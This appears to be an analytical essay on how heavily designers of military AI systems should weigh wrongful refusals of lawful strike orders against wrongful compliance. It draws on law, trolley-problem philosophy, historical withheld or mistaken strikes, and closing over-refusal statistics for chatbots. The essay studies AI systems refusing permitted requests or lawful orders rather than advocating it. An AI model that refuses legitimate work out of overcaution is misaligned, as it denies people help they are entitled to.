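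Volokh ends with a story about a Chinese law professor who hears that the British think it better for ninety-nine guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be executed. The professor asks, "Better for whom?" In a war abroad, the voters' own soldiers suffer much of the harm from wrongful refusals, while the victims of wrongful compliance are mostly foreigners who have no vote. Even for crime at home, Americans rate wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions as equally bad, according to Criminal Legal News' *Aversion to Error*. If public opinion set the ratio for strikes abroad, it would probably be well below Blackstone's ten.

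### How other branches of law treat inaction

Designers might look instead to how the law treats people who fail to act. Under the common law of England and the United States, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown in shallow water has generally broken no law. But France and Germany make it a crime to withhold help that someone could safely give, and Vermont imposes a fine of up to $100. Even under the common law, parents, lifeguards and people who created the danger must act. A system that a government buys to defend a city is more like the lifeguard than the passer-by, so the usual rule does not excuse letting a missile through.

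American police law is lenient about both errors. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed officers to shoot a fleeing suspect if they have probable cause to believe that he threatens serious physical harm. Probable cause can fall short of "more likely than not". If an officer may shoot when the chance of danger is 40 per cent, the threshold formula implies that killing a harmless person is only two thirds as bad as letting a dangerous one go. But the court was deciding when a shooting violates a suspect's constitutional rights, not what an ideal officer would do, so a designer shouldn't copy the number. As for inaction, the court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally doesn't oblige the state to protect people from private violence.

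Military law is much harsher on inaction. The American military code punishes soldiers who disobey lawful orders or neglect their duties. It allows the death penalty for those who wilfully fail to do their utmost against enemy troops they have a duty to engage, the same maximum as for premeditated murder. Soldiers in battle must also give all practicable help to friendly troops. Under international law, commanders may be criminally responsible if they fail to prevent their subordinates' war crimes.

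These penalties don't show that a wrongful refusal is as bad as an unlawful killing, because they exist partly to outweigh the fear that makes soldiers hold back under fire. A machine doesn't need to be threatened with punishment. But the troops who call for its help depend on it as much as they would on a human pilot, which is a reason to count its wrongful refusals heavily whether or not anyone can punish it.

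## Killing, letting die and the machine that holds fire

Blackstone's maxim and much of the law treat harmful acts as worse than failures to prevent harm. Many moral philosophers defend a similar principle, the doctrine of doing and allowing. It holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, even when the harms are equally severe and avoiding them would take the same sacrifice. The doctrine seems to favour refusal in military AI, because a system that carries out an unlawful strike kills people, whereas one that refuses a lawful strike usually only allows the enemy to kill.

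### Why killing might be harder to justify

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two people who can each save five others through an act that kills one. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workmen towards one man on another track. A judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and executing him. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but the judge must not frame anyone. Foot argues that this is because the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone either way and should injure as few people as possible, but the judge would injure one man to help five. Even parents, who have the strictest duty to help, may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

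Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can switch the track. A bystander who does nothing only lets the five die, yet most people still think it permissible to turn the trolley and kill the one, so Foot's distinction can't explain that judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Thomson decided in 2008 that turning the trolley was wrong after all, because people who would not turn it on themselves are not entitled to turn it on a stranger. Frances Kamm defends the distinction with a case that has five people on each track. The bystander clearly must not turn the trolley in that case, but either choice would be permissible if killing were no harder to justify than letting die.

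Warren Quinn based the doctrine on people's authority over their own bodies. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard adds that his body would not really be his either if others could demand its use whenever they needed it more. People therefore need both protection from harm and permission to withhold help. In Woollard's example, Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. He may not clear the road by pushing a boulder onto a man trapped below. But if the boulder is already rolling toward the man, Bob need not stop to block it with his car.

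### The challenges from Rachels and Kagan

James Rachels rejected the doctrine with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. *Killing and Starving to Death* argues that letting people die of hunger is therefore just as bad as killing them. Foot had used famine to support the opposite view. She wrote that something is wrong with people who let others starve, but that nearly everyone distinguishes this from sending them poisoned food.

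Shelly Kagan found a gap in Rachels's reasoning. Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, the distinction may matter in other cases, unless every moral factor adds the same amount in every situation. But Kagan also criticizes the doctrine, arguing that nobody has drawn the line between doing and allowing in a way that both fits ordinary judgments and matters morally. Under one possible test, for example, an agent kills if the victim would have lived had the agent never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so under this test the king killed his brother, although he only let him die.

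Jeff McMahan doubts that the distinction between killing and letting die can matter much morally. *doing and allowing* quotes a passage in which he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole life of the extra person who dies.

### An argument for favouring refusal

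Someone who accepts the doctrine could argue for cautious machines as follows:

1. A system that wrongfully complies kills someone.
2. A system that wrongfully refuses lets someone die.
3. Killing is harder to justify than letting die, other things being equal.
4. So a wrongful refusal should weigh less than a wrongful compliance that leaves the same number of people dead.

Three cases help test this argument. In the first, a drone receives an order to bomb four men who seem about to fire a rocket that would kill six people in a town. In the second, a missile battery receives an order to intercept an object heading for a barracks where 40 soldiers are asleep, but the object could be an airliner carrying 150 people. In the third, a drone receives an order to kill a man thought to be an enemy commander who may attack months later. If he is the commander and the drone spares him, he has a one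 in ten chance of carrying out an attack that kills five people, which averages to half a death.

This example assumes that an order is unlawful if and only if the target is innocent, and that the system has to estimate the chance of innocence. The table applies the threshold formula twice, first counting all deaths equally and then giving people the system kills three times the weight, which is an invented factor.

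| Order | Innocent people killed by wrongful compliance | Deaths after a wrongful refusal | Threshold, counting deaths alone | Threshold, if killing counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the rocket crew | 4 | 6 | 60% | 33% |
| Intercept the missile | 150 | 40 | 21% | 8% |
| Kill the commander | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 14% |

The doctrine would make the system refuse more readily in all three cases, but whether it should depends on how well the premises fit each one.

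### Does wrongful compliance kill?

If the four men are drilling a well, or the supposed commander is a schoolteacher, the drone that bombs them kills innocent people, even though the officer might otherwise have sent another aircraft. Similarly, in an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death has still killed him, even though a colleague would have done the same thing at the same moment.

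Intercepting a missile is different because it doesn't usually kill anyone. The battery risks killing people only if the object may be an airliner or debris may fall on someone. If the sensors leave no doubt that a missile is approaching over empty ground, the doctrine gives the battery no reason to hold fire.

### Does wrongful refusal let someone die?

When the drone refuses to bomb a real rocket crew, the crew kills the townspeople and the drone fails to prevent it. Foot holds that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them, though she calls the duty to prevent injury "a very strict duty indeed".

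Sparing the commander may not lead to any deaths, because he may never attack or someone may stop him first. That is a reason to hold fire, but it is separate from the difference between killing and letting die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a poisoner whose dose had a 20 per cent chance of failing has still killed the victim if the poison works. The table already accounts for the uncertainty by counting half a death, so a designer who gave killing extra weight because the attack was uncertain would count the uncertainty twice.

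The soldiers in the barracks rely on the battery, so when it holds fire it may be withdrawing protection from them. McMahan gives the example of a firefighter who places a net under someone falling from a burning building. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the falling person. McMahan thinks removing protection counts as letting die only if whoever removes it also provided it, and the protection either needs continuing effort or has not yet begun to work. An army provides its missile battery, and each interception takes a new launch. By McMahan's test, a battery that acts for the army and holds fire lets the soldiers die.

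Kamm's account suggests a harsher judgment. She argues that letting die can be more acceptable than killing partly because the victims lose only the life they would have had with the agent's help. But suppose the army relied on the battery and put the soldiers in tents instead of a shelter that would have saved 30 of them. When the battery holds fire, those 30 lose lives they would have kept if nobody had installed it. If their deaths count triple, as killings do, the threshold for refusing to intercept rises from 8 per cent to 18 per cent. To set that threshold well, designers would need to know what protection people gave up when the system arrived.

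### Are other things equal?

The argument depends on the table giving no weight to the deaths of real attackers. If killing counted triple whoever the victims were, bombing a genuine rocket crew would do 12 units of harm to prevent six, and the drone would have to refuse even if it were certain who the men were. Many philosophers avoid this result by holding that people who pose an unjust threat can become liable to be killed, meaning they lose their right not to be killed. Bystanders keep that right, so liability removes the objection to killing a real crew but doesn't make it easier to justify killing men who are drilling a well.

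The enemy commander's liability is less clear, because he may not be threatening anyone today. He may be liable for attacks on civilians he has already ordered, but killing him is harder to defend morally if he has only a rank and a vague intention. The law still generally lets a force attack enemy commanders at any time in a war, so a drone that spared him for this reason would be wrong to refuse.

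Soldiers also owe special protection to their comrades and to civilians on their own side. In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), Lazar argues that armed forces carry out duties that members of a community owe to one another, and that these duties can sometimes override other people's right to life. He thinks the duty to protect someone close can outweigh the duty not to kill an innocent bystander as a side effect when one life is at stake on each side. If the soldiers' deaths also counted triple because of this duty, the threshold for refusing to intercept would return to 21 per cent, the figure the designers would get by counting deaths alone.

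In *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, McMahan objects that the stronger version of Lazar's argument assumes people must save five even when doing so would kill a bystander. Thomson eventually denied that this is even permissible in the trolley case. Foot's example of the starving children is also a problem for Lazar, since parents have about as strong a special duty as anyone could. Lazar doesn't extend the argument to killing noncombatants intentionally, but a strike on the men drilling a well is hard to classify, since the drone targets those men but only because it mistakes them for a rocket crew. Special duties therefore make a wrongful refusal more serious, but it is doubtful that they fully cancel the extra weight of killing.

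### From "harder to justify" to "worse"

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow directly. Quinn's version of the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and letting someone die without justification may be just as bad as killing them without justification. He compares this to privacy. The police need less reason than other people to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by police is at least as bad as one by an ordinary citizen. Likewise, if a battery lets 40 soldiers die for no good reason, its inaction does not make the error minor.

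The doctrine can still affect the refusal threshold, which sets how strong the evidence must be to justify a strike. But an investigator should not use the same weighting afterwards to excuse a refusal. Kagan's point about interacting factors also counts against using one multiplier for every mission. Killing might deserve three times the weight of letting die when a drone hunts a commander, and hardly any more when a battery defends soldiers who gave up their shelter.

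### Whether the distinction applies to a machine

Woollard argues that the doctrine's protection against harm still applies when a car is driverless, but its permission to withhold help loses most of its justification. Pedestrians' bodies belong to them whoever or whatever is driving, so a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital must still stop for a pedestrian trapped in the road. The permission to withhold help exists largely to protect people's control over their own bodies, and an empty car has no such interest.

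Woollard discusses a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an empty driverless car could save the crowd by driving into the motorcyclist, who would die. If killing the motorcyclist is permissible, which is a separate question, Woollard thinks it would be too much to require of a human driver, but that regulators could reasonably require it of the car as a condition of letting it on the road.

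An uncrewed missile battery has no body to protect, so if it can destroy a missile over empty ground, nothing excuses letting the soldiers die. But if the object may be an airliner, the passengers keep their full protection against being killed. Woollard's view therefore supports caution about killing bystanders but makes it harder to excuse a system that fails to help.

Machines may be incapable of doing or allowing harm in the moral sense. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves hold that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to people, because they lack the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires. Christian List thinks such machines could be agents in much the same way as companies. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that military systems can act as extensions of the will of the people who use and deploy them. If these systems are only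 instruments, the moral question is what designers and commanders do or allow through them.

Quinn imagined a train carrying a rescuer to five dying people, with a man tied to the track ahead. If the rescuer could stop the train but lets it run on, Quinn counts this as killing the man, because the rescuer controls the train and intends it to continue. Woollard replies that control and intention are not always enough, since someone who deliberately lets a rolling log hit an enemy has only allowed the harm. Control and intention are not always necessary either, because a driver who is too frightened to swerve still does harm when the car hits a pedestrian.

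A commander who orders an unlawful strike kills through the drone on either view. Refusal is harder to classify, because the officer who ordered the interception was trying to save the soldiers and a rule in the software stopped the launch. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category. He thinks it is morally equivalent to letting die, but worse when the person who prevents the rescue doesn't own what the victims need. An army that puts a refusal rule in its own battery limits the help it gives, whereas a supplier that hid such a rule in a battery it had sold would be blocking someone else's rescue, which is harder to justify.

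### Choosing a policy for many cases

Designers choose a threshold for thousands of orders before anyone knows whom the system will kill or fail to save. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) argues that this can make it permissible to program a machine to do something a human should not do.

In their main example, three unconscious patients have a disease that will kill two of them and spare the third, depending on their blood types. A drug would cure the two but kill the one who would otherwise survive. Most people think it would be wrong for a doctor who knows which patient the disease will spare to give the drug. But if someone programs a medical robot to give it before anyone can know which patient that is, each patient's chance of dying falls from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming the robot is permissible.

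A similar argument could justify a less cautious drone. Suppose people in a border district each face a yearly risk of 10 in 10,000 of dying from rocket fire. A drone that refused fewer orders might cut that to 5 in 10,000 but add a risk of 1 in 10,000 from mistaken strikes. Each resident's total risk would fall to 6 in 10,000, so the residents would have good reason to accept the drone, even though it would probably kill some of them. But the argument doesn't work for a village across the border that never faced the rockets, because its residents would take on a risk of 1 in 10,000 and gain nothing. Deciding in advance therefore weakens the doctrine mainly when a system protects the same people it endangers.

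Johann Frick argued in 2015 that using a machine does not remove the need to justify each stage of a plan. Under his Decomposition Test, everything the machine does must be justifiable to each person when the machine does it. Frick imagines 100 children with paraplegia and an automatic process that would pick ten by lottery, kill them in medical experiments and use the results to cure the other 90. Each child might reasonably prefer a 90 per cent chance of a cure, but the process still seems wrong because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten once the lottery had picked them.

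Francis and Karhu answer that only the human decision to start the process needs justification, since the machine is not a moral agent. They also think Frick's test misidentifies what is wrong with the experiment. Pressing a button that killed ten children at random, so that doctors could study their bodies, would be just as wrong, although the studies themselves would harm nobody. But they acknowledge a difficult case for anyone who thinks that benefiting everyone in advance is always enough to justify an act. A community could fit its ambulances with brakes that won't stop for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board. This might improve everyone's chances of survival, yet it seems wrong. Francis and Karhu claim only that such a benefit provides some justification.

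Designers can't appeal to the rarity of mistakes either. Talbot and colleagues suggest that a small enough chance of harming someone might weaken the objection disproportionately. Francis and Karhu reply that if 100,000 cars each have a 0.01 per cent chance of facing a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of them faces one is only about 0.0045 per cent. A force that carries out thousands of strikes under one threshold should expect some wrongful killings, even if each strike is unlikely to cause one.

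The argument from policy is also weaker when a person can still step in. Francis and Karhu consider limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override later, because otherwise someone faces a new choice once the victims are known. A system that can refuse orders always has a human giving them. The commander who orders a strike can usually see whom it will hit, so the doctrine applies fully to that decision, however much weight the designers gave the doctrine when they set the threshold.

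## What called-off and withheld strikes show about missed lawful attacks

How much weight to give a wrongful refusal depends partly on what happens after a force passes up a lawful attack. People have often decided to hold fire, and for a few of those decisions the public record shows what officials knew, why they held back and what the target did next. The people who held back usually had the authority to order the strike, so they weren't disobeying anyone. These cases are therefore evidence about the harm from a missed attack, but not about how often a subordinate or a machine would refuse an order to attack.

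### Three chances to kill Osama bin Laden

The fullest record comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people. The United States responded with cruise missiles, one of which went astray and killed several people in a Pakistani village. Bin Laden survived and began changing his sleeping place often and unpredictably. Over the next nine months, American officials had three opportunities to try again.

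On 20 December 1998, intelligence indicated that Osama bin Laden would spend the night in part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. Gary Schroen, a CIA officer in the field, urged, "Hit him tonight." General Anthony Zinni, the regional commander, predicted that missiles would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders, and he worried about a nearby mosque. The senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff expected about half as many casualties. President Clinton's advisers thought the intelligence was only half reliable, according to a note that Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote a few weeks later. They decided not to recommend a strike. Later intelligence appeared to show that bin Laden had left his quarters before the missiles would have hit.

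In February 1999 bin Laden was staying beside a desert hunting camp, where missiles would have endangered far fewer bystanders. But the camp's visitors reportedly came from the United Arab Emirates, an American ally, and an official Emirati aircraft stood nearby. Nobody could locate bin Laden's own quarters precisely, so the military prepared to hit the main camp during one of his visits. Policymakers feared killing an Emirati prince. Clarke also thought the intelligence dubious, while Schroen thought it very reliable. Bin Laden had apparently moved on by 12 February. CIA officers hoped he would return, but in March Clarke telephoned an Emirati official to express concern about contacts with bin Laden, and within a week the camp was empty.

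The best chance probably came in May 1999, when CIA sources reported in detail on bin Laden's location in and around Kandahar for five days and nights. One senior military officer called it "a fat pitch, a home run". The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit complained of passing up three chances in 36 hours. Accounts differ on why the United States did not strike. The military officer believed the decision was based on CIA director George Tenet's estimate that the intelligence had an even chance of being right. Tenet remembered only a single uncorroborated source and a risk to bystanders. Faulty intelligence had also just led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which the commission thought may have made officials more cautious. Officials did not actively consider another missile strike on bin Laden before September 2001.

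Doubts about legality played little part. When the administration drafted an order allowing Afghan allies to kill bin Laden if they could not capture him, it argued that killing someone who posed an imminent threat was self-defence. Attorney General Janet Reno warned of retaliation but raised no legal objection. In all three cases, CIA officers who worked closely with the intelligence wanted to fire and their superiors held back. This is the reverse of a subordinate refusing an order.

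### A smaller bomb for the Hamas leadership

In September 2003 Israeli officials believed they had a rare opportunity to kill most of Hamas's leaders at one meeting in Gaza City. The year before, a one-ton bomb had killed the commander of Hamas's armed wing along with 15 civilians, according to OODA Loop (2003), a security news site. Israel National News reported that this time Israel chose a 250-kilogram laser-guided bomb to limit harm to civilians.

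*Hamas's Yassin Survives Gaza Strike* (Harel and Regular, 2003) reports that Israeli intelligence placed the meeting on the third floor. The Institute for Palestine Studies' daily chronology, *Saturday, September 6, 2003*, reports that the bomb destroyed that floor, the top one, but only lightly injured Hamas's spiritual leader, Ahmed Yassin, and 14 other people. Israeli security sources blamed the bomb's small size. But the leaders were evidently lower in the building, so a bomb of the same size might have killed them if Israel had known which floor they were on.

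Three days later, two Hamas suicide bombers killed seven soldiers near a base and six people at a Jerusalem café, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. It is unclear whether a larger bomb would have prevented those 13 deaths. Hamas leaders had threatened retaliation after the strike, so the attempt may have prompted the bombings. Hamas may also have prepared the attacks earlier, and lower-ranking members could have carried them out without the leaders.

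Israel soon had more chances. On 10 September it dropped a half-ton bomb on the home of the Hamas spokesman Mahmoud Zahar, wounding him and killing his son, a bodyguard and another Palestinian. An Israeli strike killed Yassin in March 2004. By September 2004, Israel had killed most of Hamas's leaders in Gaza, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Strikes at Hamas Training Field, Killing 14*.

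Choosing a smaller weapon falls between obeying an order and refusing it. An AI planning tool that suggested this compromise might avoid many wrongful refusals. But if a smaller bomb cuts the chance of success from 80 to 50 per cent, the attack loses three eighths of its expected benefit, and the tool's designers should count that loss even though the tool never refused.

### A funeral in Afghanistan and a cancelled strike on Iran

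In July 2006 an American drone photographed a group of Taliban fighters standing in rows in the open. NBC News put their number at 190. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reported that the military watched them for some time and concluded that they were in a cemetery, probably burying fighters killed nearby that day. NBC reported that officers wanted to attack but that the rules of engagement prohibited strikes on cemeteries. The military did not confirm this, but it said its forces held themselves to a higher moral standard than the enemy.

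If NBC was right, policy stopped an attack that the law might well have allowed. Attending a funeral does not make fighters immune from attack, though any civilian mourners would count in the proportionality assessment. If the strike was lawful, a machine enforcing the same policy would have committed a wrongful refusal, even though the military wanted the strike withheld.

The military did not say what became of the men. If they went on to kill an average of 0.05 people each, the decision not to strike led to nine or ten deaths. If coalition forces found most of them again the next week, it did little harm.

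After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump considered strikes on three fixed Iranian sites. He tweeted that he had stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand because a general told him it would kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone, as Fortune (2019) reported. Trump also said he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). A press account excerpted in the Small Wars Journal adds that the Pentagon had already given him the casualty estimate earlier that day, which would mean he changed his mind without receiving a new estimate.

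Trump's reasoning is closer to the rule that force used in self-defence must be proportionate than to the separate proportionality test in the law of war. That test counts only harm to civilians, and some or all of the 150 people might have been soldiers, so his comparison was not an application of it. He also did not claim that the law required him to stop.

John Bolton, then the national security adviser, called the cancellation the most irrational thing he ever saw a president do. Reason (2020), a libertarian magazine, replied that Trump had merely decided not to start a war with Iran. The two countries went to war in 2026. Bolton's side could argue that restraint in 2019 had encouraged Iran, and Trump's defenders that it had delayed the war by years, but neither claim can be tested.

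### Strikes that killed the wrong people

On 29 August 2021 an American drone struck a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, three men and seven children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike team had followed the car for about eight hours and concluded that it threatened American troops at the airport. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). Said told reporters that the team never tracked the Corolla that the original intelligence concerned, according to The Intercept (2021).

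Said's review found that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch, CBS News reported, but nobody noticed in time. Software that searched the video for people might have detected the child and called for a halt. It would have had more trouble catching the earlier mistake, because an aid worker loading containers into a car can look much like a bomber loading explosives.

The crew was under pressure not to miss a real attack. Three days before, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed about 180 people. A similar bomb in the Corolla might have killed as many, while the mistaken strike killed ten. If only deaths are counted, the crew should fire under the threshold formula unless the car is at least 95 per cent likely to be harmless. Haque's requirement of reasonable belief would forbid that, and troops at the gates might have stopped a real bomb without an air strike. Setting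 the threshold by the worst imaginable attack means accepting many more strikes like the one in Kabul.

Said found no violation of the law of war. If he was right, the strike was not a case of wrongful compliance, even though it killed only civilians. Human Rights Watch (2021) disputed the finding, arguing that the team had failed to take every feasible step to minimise civilian harm.

Eleven years earlier, American helicopters fired on a convoy in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed 23 civilians. An investigation by Major General Timothy McHale faulted command posts and the drone crew that supplied intelligence on the vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The helicopter crews relied on others to identify the target, as the pilot does in the farmhouse example.

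A much deadlier strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. In a letter demanding the full investigation, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault. The Pentagon had not formally released its findings by early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported, so the explanation rests on officials who spoke to journalists. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, they blamed outdated intelligence, at least in part, and failures that went back years.

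The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security, a legal journal, considers a lawful target. The order may therefore have been sound for most of the block and disastrously wrong about one building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of old data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. An AI system that checked the order against the same outdated database would have approved it. To catch the error, it would have needed recent imagery or another source showing that children now used the building.

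### Known deaths and imagined ones

Although investigators in Kabul could count the people the strike killed, nobody can count the people a missed strike would have saved, because that requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Killing bin Laden in 1999 might have prevented the attacks of September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. But Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had proposed the plot, might have found another backer, or the strike might have provoked a different attack. When Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, considered bombing an al-Qaeda site in June 1999, he noted that it might cause 60 to 65 casualties for a "slight impact" on bin Laden, and that the United States would get the blame if bin Laden responded.

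Knowing what happened later can also make a reasonable decision to call off a strike look reckless. Suppose the December 1998 strike would have killed 100 bystanders and had an even chance of killing bin Laden. On average, it would have saved more lives than it took if his death had more than about a 7 per cent chance of preventing the attacks of 2001. But officials in 1998 did not know that those attacks were coming. If they had expected another attack on the scale of the embassy bombings, his death would have needed more than about an 89 per cent chance of preventing it.

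Hindsight does not explain all the criticism. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit wrote right after the December decision that he was sure they would regret it. He wrote this before the 2001 attacks, so his judgment deserves more weight than a memoir written afterwards. Yet he was apparently wrong about that night's strike, which would have missed. The deputy director for operations on the Joint Staff knew it would have missed when he spoke to the commission, and still thought they should have taken the shot. His view is at least consistent, since he judged the decision by the odds and not by the result.

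The well-known cases are also a biased sample. People remember the chances to kill bin Laden because the September 11 attacks followed and a commission then questioned the officials involved. No commission investigates when a force spares a minor commander who later gives up fighting. Suppose that out of 1,000 withheld strikes, one spares a man who later kills 3,000 people and the others spare people who kill nobody. The average is three deaths per withheld strike and the typical number is zero, but a historian who studied only the famous case would estimate 3,000. The average depends almost entirely on how common such men are, which a handful of cases can't show.

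The known wrongful strikes are also a selective sample, since the ones with official findings tend to be large or to have happened near journalists, and militaries leave many others uninvestigated. Nor are the cases independent of one another, because officials seem to have guarded hardest against whichever error they had seen last. Israel chose its small bomb after a large one had killed civilians, and the Kabul crew fired days after a bomber had got through.

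### Whether killing leaders reduces attacks

Most of these missed chances involved leaders, so the harm from missing them depends on whether killing a leader makes a group less dangerous. Political scientists disagree about whether it does. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases of states targeting leaders and concluded that removing them is generally ineffective, particularly against large, old or religious groups. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 groups and found that those that lost a leader were more likely to end, though often not soon.

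Cause and effect are hard to separate here because governments target leaders of the groups that worry them most, and those groups may be more violent or durable whatever happens to the leader. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?*, also from 2012, tries to address this by comparing successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, as when Yassin's colleagues survived because they were meeting on a different floor from the one the bomb hit. Across 118 attempts, Johnston found that insurgent attacks were more likely to decrease after a success than after a failure.

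A refusal threshold, however, should be based on comparing a successful strike with no strike, whereas Johnston compares successful attempts with failed ones. A failed attempt may anger the targeted group and provoke attacks that would not otherwise have happened. If so, Johnston's comparison overstates what a force loses by holding fire. Refusing also avoids the risk of a failed attempt, which may be worse than no strike.

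Yassin's death shows how little a single case can settle. A 2004 commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave the reasons Israel had previously held back, including that killing him would probably increase violence in the short term and was unlikely to reduce it in the long term. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel sends Syria tough message with Hamas strike* reports that Hamas claimed two bus bombings in Beersheba in August 2004. The group could evidently still carry out attacks after losing most of its leaders in Gaza, but it might have carried out more if they had lived.

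Targets also differ in how replaceable they are. A bomb-maker with rare skills may be harder to replace than the nominal head of a large movement who has a deputy ready to take over. A system that estimated a strike's value from rank alone would often misjudge it.

### How soon another chance comes

The harm from a missed strike is what the target does before someone else stops him, so it depends heavily on how long that takes. The table gives the main reasons each strike was called off or withheld and the time until the next comparable opportunity.

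| Attack withheld or limited | Main reasons | Next chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden, December 1998 | Doubtful intelligence, bystanders | 7 weeks |
| Bin Laden, February 1999 | Emirati visitors, doubtful intelligence | 3 months |
| Bin Laden, May 1999 | Doubtful intelligence, bystanders | None before September 2001 |
| Hamas leaders, September 2003 | Civilians nearby | About 6 months, for Yassin |
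| Taliban funeral, July 2006 | Rules of engagement, according to NBC | Unknown |
| Iranian sites, June 2019 | Deaths out of proportion to a lost drone | Within days, if Trump had wanted it |

None of these officials is on record as holding back because the attack would have been unlawful. Some of their concerns, especially the number of bystanders, are also legally relevant, but the officials treated them as matters of policy or prudence. An AI that refused only unlawful orders might have let most of these strikes proceed.

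Suppose a target kills an average of 0.2 people a month, and a mistaken strike would kill ten, as in Kabul. If another chance to strike will come tomorrow, waiting would lead to less than 0.01 deaths on average, and under the threshold formula the system should refuse if the chance that the target is innocent is more than about 0.07 per cent. The threshold rises to 11 per cent if the wait is six months, and to 36 per cent if it is 28 months, roughly the gap between May 1999 and September 2001. For a target as dangerous as bin Laden, the threshold is above 90 per cent even for a short wait, but hardly any targets are that dangerous, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

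In the historical cases, the harm from missing a lawful strike ranges from none, as in December 1998, to possibly thousands of deaths. The sample is too small and unusual for its average to be a sound basis for a ratio of harms. The wait for another chance to strike is more useful to designers, because a commander can often estimate whether a target will still be within reach tomorrow, whereas predicting whom the target will kill over the next two years is mostly guesswork.

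How long a force waits for another chance also depends on what it does in the meantime. Because of Clarke's telephone call, the CIA apparently lost a place where it hoped to find bin Laden again, and bin Laden learned from the missile strikes of August 1998 to keep moving. A target who survives an attack knows he is being hunted, but one whom a drone has only watched may not. A system that refuses a strike but keeps the target in view may therefore preserve a chance that a hasty miss would have destroyed. In May 1999, when officials passed up three opportunities in 36 hours, a system that deferred a strike for a few hours to get a second source might have lost very little.

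## What language models' refusals show so far

Past strikes give some idea of the harm a wrongful refusal can do, but not of how often a machine would wrongly refuse. The best evidence on that comes from language models, which have refused enough requests for researchers to count the refusals. Most of the counts cover civilian chatbots, but a few tests use military questions.

### Over-refusal in civilian chatbots

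Companies train chatbots to decline harmful requests, but the chatbots also decline some harmless requests that look similar. Researchers call this over-refusal. XSTest, a test from 2023, measures it with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *From Rogue to Safe AI* describes OR-Bench, a larger test from 2024, as having 80,000 harmless prompts, a harder set of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

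In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models on XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of XSTest prompts, so the test barely distinguishes between them any more. They refused between 6 and 33 per cent of prompts on the hard part of OR-Bench, and between 15 and 45 per cent on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts.

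Jordan also tested models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The results help show whether the models differ in their thresholds or in how well they discriminate. The table shows both results and the d' they imply.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench, hard part) | Harmful prompts refused (HarmBench) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 98% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 82% | 2.4 |
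| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 94% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 92% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 26% | 94% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 10% | 71% | 1.8 |

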